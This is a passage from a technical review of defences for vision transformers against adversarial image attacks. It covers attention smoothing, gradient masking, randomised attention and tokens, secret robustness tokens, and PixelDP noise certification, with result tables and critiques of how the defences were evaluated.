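Gu, Tresp and Qin propose Smoothed Attention, which divides every score by a temperature $T$ greater than 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/T}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}/T}} .$$

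The defender can apply temperature scaling to a trained model without changing the weights. At temperatures up to 1.3, it lowered the fooling rate of DeiT-tiny and DeiT-small with little loss of clean accuracy, but it hardly helped Swin.

The table uses the formula to calculate the effect of a temperature of 1.3 on a head that favours one of 197 tokens and treats the others equally. The last two columns give the noise left in the output when a defender adds independent noise of size $\sigma$ to the head's value vectors.

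| Weight on the favoured token, T = 1 | Weight, T = 1.3 | Noise left, T = 1 | Noise left, T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.12σ | 0.09σ |
| 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.50σ | 0.23σ |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.90σ | 0.62σ |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99σ | 0.91σ |

Smoothing helps most when the patch receives only part of the head's attention. It doesn't cap the weight, so an attacker can restore the original weight by increasing the patch's lead in score by 30%. Smoothing may even make this easier. When the weight is 0.99, its derivative with respect to the score is 0.01. Smoothing raises that derivative to 0.06, which gives PGD a gradient through the attention weights that is six times as large.

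The white-box attacks that Gu, Tresp and Qin report targeted the classification loss, so they don't show how Smoothed Attention would perform against an attack on the attention scores. The theoretical argument, that smoothing brings the attacked output closer to the clean one, is also incomplete. It is plausible when an adversarial token dominates, but if a head correctly concentrates on one token in the clean image, smoothing moves its output away from the clean one even without an attack.

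A defence can also look for adversarial tokens before they reach the first attention layer. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) turns each token into a probability distribution and measures its distance from the average distribution for clean images at the same position. It then applies a random sequence of projections, contractions and softmax transformations to the tokens farthest from that average (a minimum of two to eight, depending on the setting). On ViT-B/16 and DINOv2, accuracy under four known patch attacks stayed within two to three percentage points of the clean baseline.

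In the threat model, the attacker has full knowledge of the network but uses a patch trained in advance. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that the random transformations would make an adaptive attack very difficult. But an attacker who knows the detector could instead try to make the patch's tokens look statistically ordinary, so that the defence leaves them unchanged.

### What flat attention costs the defender

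The two noise columns above show how resisting a patch can conflict with injecting noise. In the head with half its weight on one token, smoothing reduces that token's weight to 0.23, but it also reduces the defender's noise from 0.50σ to 0.23σ. Whether this trade-off hurts the defense depends on the attack.

Suppose first that the attacker controls only the favoured token and shifts its value by a vector of length $\delta$. With the weights held fixed, the output moves by $0.50\delta$ before smoothing and $0.23\delta$ afterwards. Smoothing shrinks the attack's effect and the noise by almost the same factor, so the noise hides the attack about as well as before, and the rest of the image now has more influence on the output.

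An attack on the whole image that shifts every value by the same $\delta$ moves the output by $\delta$ at any temperature. The noise still falls to 0.23σ, so the ratio of attack to noise rises from about $2.0\,\delta/\sigma$ to $4.3\,\delta/\sigma$.

Flatter attention and independent value noise are therefore compatible against a single patch, but they work against each other when the perturbation covers the whole image. Both claims are predictions from the formula, because Gu, Tresp and Qin tested smoothing without injected noise.

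### When large scores hide the gradient

Concentrated attention can also make a transformer look more robust than it is. In the usual 32-bit format, $e^{-x}$ rounds to zero once $x$ exceeds about 104, and in 16-bit format once $x$ exceeds about 17. A token whose score lies that far below the highest gets a weight of exactly zero and sends no gradient back through its score. Jain and Dutta (2024) argue in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* that such underflow in the softmax of every attention block causes gradient masking and weakens PGD and similar attacks.

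Underflow differs from the small gradients that Lovisotto and colleagues measured. PGD uses only the sign of the total gradient, so a small contribution through the attention weights still determines that sign where the contribution through the values is even smaller, but a contribution that underflows to zero has no effect.

Jain and Dutta's remedy, Adaptive Attention Scaling, adjusts the factors that multiply the attention scores before the softmax. It runs clean training images through the original and rescaled models and changes the factors to increase LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, between the two. The motivation is that gradients of robust models tend to resemble visible features of the image, while masked gradients look like noise. The factors then stay fixed while the attacker runs a normal white-box attack on the rescaled model.

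Jain and Dutta tested this on an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 for CIFAR-10. GAMA is a gradient attack that initially also pushes the logits away from those of the clean image.

| L∞ budget in grey levels | PGD, 100 steps | PGD with rescaling | GAMA | GAMA with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 59.8% | 57.6% |
| 16 | 43.0% | 35.4% | 40.0% | 35.0% |

Even 1,000 steps of PGD on the original model did not close the gap. Another sign of masking appeared at very large budgets. The original model still classified some images correctly under 20-step PGD with a budget of 100 grey levels, but with rescaling its accuracy reached zero at a budget of about 60.

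Rescaling attention scores inside the network changes what it computes, unlike dividing the final logits by a constant, as in Croce and Hein's example. Clean accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 87.3%, but the change to the network could still have caused some of the lost robustness. Jain and Dutta could check this by testing the adversarial images found on the rescaled model against the original one.

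They also used the rescaling during adversarial training, repeating it every few epochs so that the model learned with smaller scores. Under AutoAttack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.1% to 56.6%. With TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's outputs for clean and attacked images, it rose from 54.0% to 57.3%.

These results suggest that testing an adversarially trained vision transformer with PGD or GAMA alone may overstate its robustness by two or three percentage points at a budget of 8 grey levels. An error of that size would matter for a defence that gains only one or two points. It wouldn't overturn the large differences that Shao and colleagues measured between undefended transformers and convolutional networks at small budgets, although masking could be stronger in undefended models.

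Jain and Dutta's results also complicate the case for Smoothed Attention. Making the scores smaller is the same operation as raising the temperature. Gu, Tresp and Qin found that this protected against patches, but when Jain and Dutta added their rescaling to the same kind of patch attack on an ordinarily trained ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 70.5%. The experiments used different datasets, patch sizes and scaling factors, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Lower scores could both reduce a patch's influence and give the attacker better gradients, and which effect is larger could depend on the model and the attack.

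### Randomising which tokens and features attention compares

A defender can also make attention itself random. Gu and colleagues, in their work on non-additive randomness, propose three methods that don't add noise to activations:

- Patch permutation selects between 1% and 10% of the patches at random and shuffles their position vectors before the first attention layer. The model sees the right patches but believes that some are in the wrong place.
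- Patch dropping removes each patch token with a probability between 1% and 10%, and the remaining layers process the shorter sequence.
- Attention perturbation removes random entries from the queries and the same entries from the keys, then computes the scores from what is left.

All three make new random choices in every run. A short calculation shows what attention perturbation does to the scores. If $b_m$ is 0 with probability $\alpha$ and 1 otherwise, the new score is

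$$s'_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_m b_m\, q_{im} k_{jm},$$

and its average is $(1-\alpha)\,s_{ij}$. If the layer doesn't compensate for this, removing a tenth of the entries also raises the temperature to about 1.11. The same entries disappear for every token, so, as with noise on the query, broad attention averages out the errors less than it does independent score noise.

The attacker can query the model and see its output probabilities, but doesn't know the architecture or the defence. Gu and colleagues used the Square attack with a perturbation budget of 0.03 and 100 iterations. For comparison, they added Gaussian noise to the activations of all layers in the same transformers. They call this Parametric Noise Injection, but they used a fixed noise level and didn't retrain the transformers, so it lacks the learned noise scale of the original method.

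| Defence | ViT-tiny, clean accuracy | ViT-tiny, attack fails | ViT-small, clean accuracy | ViT-small, attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 0.9% | 81.4% | 1.2% |
| Noise on the image | 75.2% | 41.1% | 81.4% | 72.0% |
| Noise on activations in all layers | 74.8% | 72.2% | 81.4% | 33.5% |
| Random resizing and padding | 74.2% | 63.2% | 81.0% | 89.5% |
| Patch permutation | 75.5% | 64.2% | 81.4% | 92.6% |
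| Patch dropping | 75.1% | 70.0% | 81.4% | 90.6% |
| Attention perturbation | 74.6% | 72.1% | 81.0% | 95.4% |

On ViT-small, patch permutation stopped far more attacks than activation noise at the same clean accuracy. On ViT-tiny, activation noise did slightly better than attention perturbation on both measures. Gu and colleagues conclude from curves over many settings that their methods offer the better trade-off in models of all sizes, but the ViT-tiny results suggest the advantage is sometimes small. The comparison also can't show whether noise works better in attention or feed-forward layers, because the activation noise was in both at once.

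Gu and colleagues discuss an attacker who knows about the randomness and averages over it, but they didn't test one. They argue that averaged gradients would still be wrong because the network is highly nonlinear. That argument is unconvincing, because averaging gradients over runs does estimate the gradient of the network's average output, which the attacker needs. Their other argument, that averaging takes many queries, is better, but with the 5,000 queries that Square makes in AutoAttack, an attacker could evaluate 100 candidate images 50 times each.

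### A random token that bypasses the softmax

Gong and colleagues add a random token $r$ to the input of each attention layer. In ordinary attention, $r$ would compete with the image tokens for weight. Their "local softmax" instead normalises only the scores between image tokens and uses the raw product for $r$. The output for token $i$ becomes

$$o_i + (q_i\cdot k_r)\,v_r, \qquad k_r = rW_K,\quad v_r = rW_V .$$

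The layer discards the output for $r$ itself, so the number of tokens stays the same.

The random term is added after the weighted average, so the averaging in that layer doesn't dilute it. Every image token receives a multiple of the same vector $v_r$. If the queries cluster, as Lovisotto and colleagues describe, many of these multiples have the same sign, and later attention layers will not average them away. The design thus avoids the main weakness of independent noise on the values.

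However, the random term does not have mean zero. Because $r$ appears in both factors, $r$ and $-r$ give the same result. If the entries of $r$ are independent with standard deviation $s$, the average of the random term is

$$s^2\, q_i W_K^\top W_V ,$$

a fixed linear function of the query. An attacker who averages over many runs would therefore face a stable network with this extra term, and the weights have adapted to it during training.

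At test time, the defence draws one token $r_1$, then computes a second, $r_2$, by gradient steps that make its effect on the attacker's gradient as different as possible from that of $r_1$. Computing $r_2$ requires only the layer's weights, not the image. The defence then uses one of the two tokens at random. An attack step computed under one token is meant to work badly under the other. But if the two effects point in opposite directions, they partly cancel when an attacker averages over both.

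Gong and colleagues combined the random tokens with adversarial training and tested them with white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 grey levels. The full system is called ReiT.

| Model and training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, ordinary training | 96.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same with ReiT | 96.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ViT-S, adversarial training | 86.6% | 51.5% | 47.7% |
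| The same with ReiT | 86.6% | 52.9% | 49.7% |
| DeiT-S, TRADES | 84.0% | 53.1% | 49.1% |
| The same with ReiT | 83.4% | 53.8% | 55.0% |

The random tokens gave no protection against PGD without adversarial training, and added only about one percentage point of accuracy with it. When Gong and colleagues repeated the test ten times on an adversarially trained DeiT-T, accuracy under PGD was 50.3% with a standard deviation of 0.8, compared with 49.3% for the model without random tokens. In the same model, $r_1$ alone gave no improvement under PGD, so the small gain depended on the optimised second token.

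The larger gains are less reliable. DeiT-S with ReiT is more accurate under AutoAttack than under plain PGD. This shouldn't happen, and it suggests that the randomness disrupted AutoAttack.

ReiT similarly raised the adversarially trained ViT-S's accuracy from 0.9% to 26.6% under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. DeepFool stops just beyond the decision boundary, so a new random token can restore the correct answer. A slightly larger perturbation might remove this gain. The attackers had access to the randomised model, but none in the main experiments averaged over the random tokens.

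### Tokens that the attacker doesn't have

Robustness Tokens are learned and fixed, and the defender keeps them secret. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, append ten such tokens to the input of a pretrained transformer and leave its weights unchanged. If token $i$ gives total weight $w_i$ to the added tokens, and $\bar v_i$ is the weighted average of their values, a head in the first attention layer outputs

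$$(1-w_i)\,o_i + w_i\,\bar v_i .$$

The added tokens take weight from all the image tokens, including a hostile one, and contribute a learned correction.

To train them, Pulfer and colleagues attack each image $x$ on the original model $f$, which gives $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$. They then maximise

$$\cos\big(f([r,x]),\,f(x)\big) + \cos\big(f([r,x_{\mathrm{adv}}]),\,f(x)\big),$$

where $r$ now stands for the ten tokens. The first term keeps the features of clean images the same, and the second moves the features of attacked images back to their clean values. Training took fewer than 200 steps of eight images each.

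The ImageNet results are for DINOv2, a widely used pretrained vision transformer. PGD has an L∞ budget of 8 grey levels. Each cell gives the accuracy without and with the added tokens.

| Model size | Clean images | PGD, 30 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80.0% / 78.5% | 0.0% / 31.9% | 0.5% / 29.5% |
| Base | 83.4% / 83.1% | 0.0% / 50.0% | 0.9% / 46.4% |
| Large | 85.5% / 84.2% | 0.3% / 62.9% | 1.8% / 60.1% |

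The attacker computed every adversarial image on the published model, without the added tokens, so the images had to transfer to a modified network the attacker had never used. Pulfer and colleagues call these attacks white-box because the attacker knows the published model and its training data. But the figures measure protection against an attacker who doesn't know the defence, and they aren't comparable with white-box results for adversarial training.

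The secret may also be easy to approximate. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train similar tokens quickly, in about 6,200 gradient computations by their count. They point out that the defender can vary the number of tokens, their values and the layers where they appear. An attacker could respond by training several sets and looking for a perturbation that works against all of them. Since every set is trained to restore the same clean features, perturbations might transfer well between sets, but the published experiments don't test this.

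The tokens may work partly by repairing massive activations, the few very large values that Fahradyan and colleagues linked to robustness. In the large DINOv2 model, an attack on a sample image made the largest activations much smaller, and the tokens restored them to normal. In DeiT-III, another pretrained transformer, the attack made them larger instead, so the tokens can't simply be replacing lost activations in every model.

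## Does noise placed after an attention block still protect the network?

Most of the defences covered so far were evaluated by their accuracy under particular attacks, and a stronger attack can lower that accuracy. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) instead use a method called PixelDP, which adds noise inside the network, to prove that no attack up to a certain size can change the answer. The proof works only if the defender knows how strongly the layers before the noise can amplify a change in the image. This amplification is easy to limit in a convolution but hard in attention.

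### How calibrated noise gives a guarantee

Differential privacy is a standard from data protection. It limits how much the output of a random computation on a database may depend on one person's record. PixelDP treats the image as the database and the attacker's change as the altered record. Let $A(x)$ be the class scores, each between 0 and 1, that the noisy network computes for image $x$. For every image $x'$ within a distance $L$ of $x$, and every set $S$ of possible outputs, the noise has to ensure that

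$$P(A(x)\in S) \le e^{\kappa}\,P(A(x')\in S) + \beta .$$

The constants $\kappa$ and $\beta$ (written $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ in the privacy literature) set the strength of the guarantee. If the inequality holds for the noisy activations, it also holds for anything a network computes from them, so the layers after the noise can be of any kind.

The inequality also limits how far the average scores can move. An attack can lower the average score of the winning class $k$ to no less than $(\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)]-\beta)/e^{\kappa}$, and it can raise the average score of a rival class $i$ to no more than $e^{\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}[A_i(x)]+\beta$. The winner stays ahead of every rival if

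$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)] > e^{2\kappa}\max_{i\neq k}\mathbb{E}[A_i(x)] + (1+e^{\kappa})\,\beta .$$

If $\kappa = 1$, $\beta = 0.05$ and a single rival class has all the remaining score, the winning class needs an average score of just over 90%. The defender estimates the averages by running the network many times, so the guarantee is statistical. Lecuyer and colleagues typically needed 300 runs to certify an image and 25 to classify it without a certificate.

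The required noise depends on the sensitivity of the layers before it. If $g$ stands for those layers, the sensitivity for L2 changes is

$$\Delta = \max_{x\neq x'} \frac{\|g(x)-g(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|},$$

and Gaussian noise needs the standard deviation

$$\sigma = \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\beta)}\;\frac{\Delta L}{\kappa},$$

which is $2.54\,\Delta L$ for the constants above. Twice the sensitivity requires twice the noise. For a linear layer, $\Delta$ is the largest singular value of the weight matrix.

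Training can undo this calibration. Larger activations make the same noise relatively smaller, so gradient descent tends to enlarge the weights before the noise. Lecuyer and colleagues warn that this voids the guarantee, and they force $\Delta$ back to a fixed value throughout training. Training without the noise doesn't solve the problem, because certified accuracy then drops almost to zero.

The method worked in convolutional networks, with a moderate loss of clean accuracy. Noise sized for $L = 0.1$ lowered it from 95.5% to 87.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.5% to 68.3% on ImageNet. The ImageNet model had a certified accuracy of 59% for L2 changes of up to 0.09.

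### Why attention and skip connections get in the way

A function with a finite sensitivity over all possible inputs is called Lipschitz. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention is not Lipschitz. The simplest case has tokens that are single numbers $x_j$ and scores $c\,x_i x_j$. If $x_i = 0$, all its scores are zero, the weights are equal, and the output is the mean of the tokens. A small increase in $x_i$ shifts weight towards the large positive tokens and away from the large negative ones. The output then changes at the rate

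$$c\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{1}{N}$$

for $N$ tokens. If half of the tokens equal $R$ and the other half $-R$, the rate is about $cR^2$, which has no upper limit as $R$ grows.

In a vision transformer this extreme case can't occur, because layer normalisation fixes the length of each token before attention. Apart from learned constants, a token with 768 entries has a length of about 27.7. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) also argues that the missing global bound matters little in practice, since real inputs are finite. However, a finite bound can still be far too large to use. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, reviews several such bounds. One of them, from Castin and colleagues, states that for $n$ tokens of length at most $r$, a head has a sensitivity of at most

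$$\sqrt{3}\;\|W_V\|\,\sqrt{\Big\|\tfrac{W_Q W_K^\top}{\sqrt d}\Big\|^2 r^4\,(4n+1) + n}\,,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest singular value.

For 197 tokens, heads of width 64 and matrices whose largest singular value is 1, the bound on sensitivity is about 4,700. Lovisotto and colleagues measured a largest singular value of 61 for $W_Q W_K^\top$ in a trained ViT-B, which raises the bound to about 280,000. PixelDP would then need about 280,000 times as much noise as it does after a layer with a sensitivity of 1. The true sensitivity is probably much smaller, but a certificate requires a proven bound.

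Kim and colleagues propose a version of attention that does have a global bound. Its scores depend on the squared distance between query and key, as in non-local means, and queries and keys share one matrix. For a single head of the same size, with all matrices again of size 1, their formula gives a bound of about 24. A defender would have to train a new model to use this version of attention.

Layer normalisation, which begins every transformer block, poses another difficulty because it magnifies changes to tokens whose entries are nearly equal. Lecuyer and colleagues removed a similar step, the standardisation of the input image, from their networks because it made the sensitivity depend on the image.

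Skip connections matter because the layers after the noise must receive information about the image only through the noisy values. Noise on the output of an attention or feed-forward layer can meet this condition, because the next layers receive only the sum of that output and the skip connection. Adding the noise before or after this addition gives the same result. The defender then has to count the skip connection as part of $g$. If the layer has sensitivity $K$, the sum has sensitivity at most $1 + K$, by a rule that Luo derives for residual networks.

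Noise on the values inside an attention head can fail the condition. Under uniform attention, every token receives the same averaged noise, so the differences between tokens pass along the skip connection without noise. An attacker can change those differences without the noise masking the change, so no choice of $\sigma$ gives a certificate.

### PixelDP in a vision transformer

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, avoid these problems by adding the noise directly after the patch embedding, which is linear and has no normalisation or skip connection before it. They trained ViT-Tiny from scratch on images of 32 × 32 pixels, cut into 64 patches, with 192 numbers per token. After every training step they rescaled the patch embedding so that its sensitivity was exactly 1. For comparison, they trained ResNet-50 with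 noise after its first convolution. The table shows accuracy on clean images for Gaussian noise, with one noisy run per image.

| Dataset and network | No noise | L = 0.03 (σ = 0.08) | L = 0.1 (σ = 0.25) | L = 0.3 (σ = 0.76) | L = 1 (σ = 2.54) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 91.6% | 83.0% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny | 92.9% | 84.8% | 70.2% | 43.0% | 21.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 68.7% | 57.5% | 39.5% | 22.3% |
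| CIFAR-100, ViT-Tiny | 72.8% | 56.2% | 39.7% | 19.9% | 5.3% |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 97.1% | 96.7% | 94.9% | 85.2% | 50.8% |
| SVHN, ViT-Tiny | 97.0% | 95.2% | 83.5% | 19.6% | 19.6% |

As the theory predicts, accuracy falls when the noise grows. The transformer loses more accuracy than the convolutional network at every noise level. On CIFAR-10 at $L = 0.1$, it loses 23 percentage points, compared with 11 for ResNet-50.

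Yan and colleagues trained each model only once, and at least one entry in the table depends heavily on chance. On SVHN at $L = 0.3$, the transformer reached 19.6%, which is the share of the most common digit. A second run, calibrated by a slightly different formula, used almost the same noise (0.75 instead of 0.76) and reached 41.9%. They therefore base their claims on the large effects that recur across datasets.

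Their ImageNet experiment suggests that the transformer's later layers don't cause the larger loss. Following Lecuyer and colleagues, they put an autoencoder, a small network trained to reproduce its input, in front of the classifier and added the noise after the autoencoder's first convolution. They then froze the autoencoder and fine-tuned a pretrained classifier. At $L = 0.1$, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 73.7% for the convolutional network Inception-v3 and from 81.1% to 77.0% for ViT-Base. At $L = 1$, it was 50.9% and 51.8%. The two architectures thus lost about the same amount with the same noisy front end. The small transformer's greater loss on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from its patch embedding or from training from scratch. But this design cleans a noisy image before the transformer receives it, so it doesn't test noise between the transformer's layers.

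PixelDP can also use Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise. In the transformer, this version reached only 28.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $L = 0.03$, even though the noise was smaller than in the Gaussian version. The cause was the limit on the patch embedding, which the original method computes by adding up all the weights of a colour channel. Patches don't overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only a sixteenth of those weights, and the rule shrank the signal far more than necessary. Accuracy rose to 70.8% with the exact limit for non-overlapping patches, and to 85.5% with the Gaussian version's limit on the largest singular value.

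That repair invalidated the usual Laplace certificate, so Yan and colleagues derived another from a known privacy result. The new certificate doesn't depend on the number of activations, but it needs 1.47 times as much noise as the Gaussian version for the same guarantee. All three Laplace runs used the same noise, and the size of the signal it was added to decided whether the network could learn.

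### What the certificate costs

Noise on the input image gives a stronger guarantee. Yan and colleagues trained the same ViT-Tiny with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ on the pixels and used the standard randomised smoothing certificate. For L2 changes of up to 0.05, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.8%, compared with 51.7% for the repaired Laplace model, which had almost the same ordinary accuracy, and 57.7% for the Gaussian model with noise after the patch embedding.

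Part of the gap comes from the formulas. At this noise level and a radius of 0.05, randomised smoothing certifies an image if the winning class gets 58% of the votes and a single rival gets the rest, while the Gaussian PixelDP formula requires 77%. The patch embedding may also widen the gap, because the constraint fixes only its largest singular value. In a random matrix of this shape, the smallest singular value is about a third of the largest, so noise of the same $\sigma$ is about three times as large relative to the signal in the image directions that the embedding shrinks most as in those it shrinks least.

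With the same noise and training schedule, adversarial training raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.0% to 53.3% at a radius of 0.05 and from 32.7% to 43.4% at 0.10. However, adding the noise to adversarial training lowered accuracy under actual attacks. The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 for an L2 budget of 0.5.

| Attack | Adversarial training alone | Adversarial training with PixelDP |
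|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 66.7% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 54.2% | 51.1% |
| PGD averaged over the noise (EOT) | 54.2% | 50.2% |
| AutoAttack | 52.3% | 41.5% |

AutoAttack lowered the noisy model's accuracy by almost nine points more than PGD with EOT did, compared with only two points more in the model without noise. PGD with EOT therefore overstated the noisy model's robustness, even though it averages gradients. Yan and colleagues ran AutoAttack against predictions averaged over eight runs, so the low accuracy isn't an artefact of judging single noisy predictions.

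Yan and colleagues used an attack five times as large as the changes the noise was sized for, which puts PixelDP at a disadvantage. Still, a defender who uses PixelDP gains a guarantee against small changes but loses accuracy on clean images and under larger attacks. Lecuyer and colleagues had found PixelDP about as robust as adversarial training under L2 attacks, but their comparison model had been trained against L∞ attacks. Yan and colleagues trained both models against L2 attacks, which makes their comparison fairer.

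### Noise after the first attention block

In a control experiment on SVHN, Yan and colleagues moved the noise from the patch embedding to after the first attention block. Accuracy stayed close to the noise-free 97% at every level from $L = 0.03$ to $L = 1$, for both Gaussian and Laplace noise. The same nominal noise after the patch embedding had reduced accuracy to 83.5% at $L = 0.1$ and left the transformer guessing the most common digit at $L = 1$.

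The noise didn't harm clean accuracy in this experiment, but Yan and colleagues rightly reject the conclusion that it defends the network without a trade-off. They had no usable bound on the sensitivity of the layers before the noise, so they couldn't certify any robustness. They also report no attacks on these models, so the experiment leaves open whether the noise hindered an attacker at all.

Averaging in later attention layers can't alone explain why moving the noise one block later made such a difference. Uniform attention over 64 patch tokens would reduce independent noise to an eighth of its size. But noise added after the patch embedding passes through all the same attention layers and one more, and it still destroyed accuracy. The skip connection also preserves each token's own noise.

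The other explanation is that training enlarged the signal in front of the noise. If the tokens $z$ grow by a factor $c$ before the defender adds noise $\xi$, the next layer normalisation computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(c\,z + \xi) = \mathrm{LN}\big(z + \xi/c\big),$$

apart from a tiny constant that implementations add to prevent division by zero. The later layers then receive noise of size $\sigma/c$. To offset the increase from $L = 0.03$ to $L = 1$, the signal would have to grow 33-fold, which two successive weight matrices can achieve if each grows about sixfold. At the patch embedding, Yan and colleagues prevented such growth by rescaling the weights after every step. After the attention block nothing prevented it.

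The attacker's change grows by the same factor $c$, so the noise is $c$ times weaker relative to it. The learned noise of Rakin and colleagues failed similarly under ordinary training, but because the noise shrank rather than because the signal grew. If the signal grew in the transformer, the noise there probably gives little protection either.

Yan and colleagues conclude that placement determines whether the noise takes effect. But their control changed two things at once, because moving the noise also removed the constraint on the layers before it. They don't report how large the tokens became, which would have been the most direct evidence for signal growth, and they ran this control on only one dataset.

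### Noise after a frozen block

Preble and colleagues' study of structured noise includes a vision transformer in which the signal could not grow. They fine-tuned a small pretrained ViT on CIFAR-10 to over 98% accuracy and added noise in its first block, again freezing the layers up to that point.

Preble and colleagues describe the noise point as the output of the first transformer block, but the software module they name is the dropout step of the block's output stage. This suggests that the noise is added at the end of the feed-forward branch, just before the skip connection joins. Since the next layers receive only the sum, noise there has the same effect as noise on the output of the whole block. The position does affect the noise's covariance, which follows the shifts that attacks cause at that point. If the module's name is a reliable guide, the covariance describes changes in the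 feed-forward output and leaves out changes that the skip connection carries. They also averaged over tokens, so every token has the same covariance.

They tested the transformer with PGD at budgets of 4 and 8 grey levels. Clean accuracy fell as the noise increased. Accuracy under attack was highest at an intermediate noise level, with a variance per activation of 1 for the weaker attack and 4 for the stronger one. At these levels, structured noise did significantly better than unstructured noise. Each result comes from four fine-tuned models. With groups of four, their two-sided test reaches significance only if every model in one group beats every model in the other, so the difference was at least consistent.

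The attacks were too weak for the comparison. Preble and colleagues used AutoPGD and the Square attack on their convolutional network but only PGD on the transformer, and again did not mention EOT. It is also unclear whether PGD targeted the noisy network or the original one.

The frozen layers still help distinguish between the two explanations, signal growth and better averaging. Freezing prevents the signal from growing before the noise is added, but the later attention layers can still learn to average the noise out better. Clean accuracy still fell with more noise, so averaging did not neutralise it. We would expect this result if the noise disappeared in Yan and colleagues' control because the signal grew. The comparison is loose because the two studies differ in dataset, pretraining and the shape of the noise, and neither reports the size of the noise relative to the signal after the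 first block.

| Position of the noise | Signal before the noise can't grow | Signal before the noise can grow |
|---|---|---|
| After the patch embedding | Clean accuracy falls (Yan and colleagues, three datasets) | No published test in a vision transformer |
| In or after the first block | Clean accuracy falls (Preble and colleagues, CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy stays near the baseline (Yan and colleagues, SVHN) |

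A simple way to separate the explanations would be to fill the empty cell by repeating the SVHN experiment with noise after the patch embedding but without rescaling its weights. If signal growth is the cause, accuracy should return to about 97% there too. If the attention block itself makes the difference, accuracy should still fall.

The researcher could then put the noise after the first block and freeze everything before it, using weights from noise-free training. Accuracy should fall as the noise rises if signal growth is the explanation, but stay high if averaging is. Recording the standard deviation of the tokens before the noise and the effective number of tokens in the later attention layers would help in both experiments. A network could also learn to place its signal in directions where the noise does less harm, without making the tokens larger. To test for this, the researcher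 could let the first block train but rescale its output to a fixed size before adding the noise. Attacking each version with EOT would then measure how much protection the remaining noise gives.

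## How much of the robustness gain survives in transformers?

For vision transformers, the measured robustness gain from injecting noise into a network depends heavily on the comparison. A defender can compare the noisy network to the same network without a defence, to the same network with noise on the image, or to an adversarially trained network, and can repeat each comparison with an attacker who averages the noise away. Much of the evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who in 2023 tested noise on hidden features in two convolutional networks and two transformers.

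### Compared with no defence

Their randomised feature defence adds new Gaussian noise to a hidden layer's output each time the network runs, and it needs no retraining. In the main experiments, they added the noise at the penultimate layer. For comparison, they also added Gaussian noise to the image, a defence that Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* for services that reveal only a model's answers.

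Adding more noise usually increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues therefore chose noise levels that lowered clean accuracy by about one or two percentage points on ImageNet, and about two or four on CIFAR-10. They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset with Square, NES and SignHunt at an L∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. They counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in most of nine further runs.

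The table shows robust accuracy on ImageNet after 10,000 queries of the Square attack, using the better of the two noise levels for each defence. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Network | No defence | Noise on the image | Noise on hidden features | Share of clean accuracy kept with feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.0% | 17.8% | 22.2% | 31% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 39.8% | 41.5% | 53% |
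| ViT | 0.0% | 60.9% | 62.9% | 81% |
| DeiT | 0.0% | 67.2% | 69.1% | 86% |

Compared with no defence, feature noise increases robustness by 63 percentage points in ViT and 69 in DeiT, but only 41 in ResNet-50 and 22 in VGG19. So the defence carries over to transformers, at least against this attack. But adding noise to the image produces almost the same gains, which suggests that transformers benefit from random noise in general rather than from noise at a particular hidden layer.

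### Are transformers more robust to begin with?

Under the Square attack at this budget, all four undefended networks fell to about zero accuracy, which rules out the explanation that transformers are harder to attack even without noise. After only 1,000 queries, DeiT had a small advantage, classifying 6.4% of the images correctly compared with 3.5% for ResNet-50.

Differences in training also weaken the early claims that undefended transformers are more robust. Aldahdooh and colleagues, who ranked transformers higher overall, used plain vision transformers pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, but trained their convolutional networks from scratch on the standard version. Their ranking also depended on the attack. Under PGD with an L∞ budget of one grey level, ResNet did about as well as ViT-L and better than ViT-B.

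*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared the two architectures under the same training conditions. According to a summary in *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (Zhao, Proshkin and colleagues, 2025), ResNet-50 was as robust as DeiT-S under PGD, AutoAttack and patch attacks when trained with the optimiser and data augmentation normally used for transformers. The apparent advantage of transformers under attack therefore came from their training.

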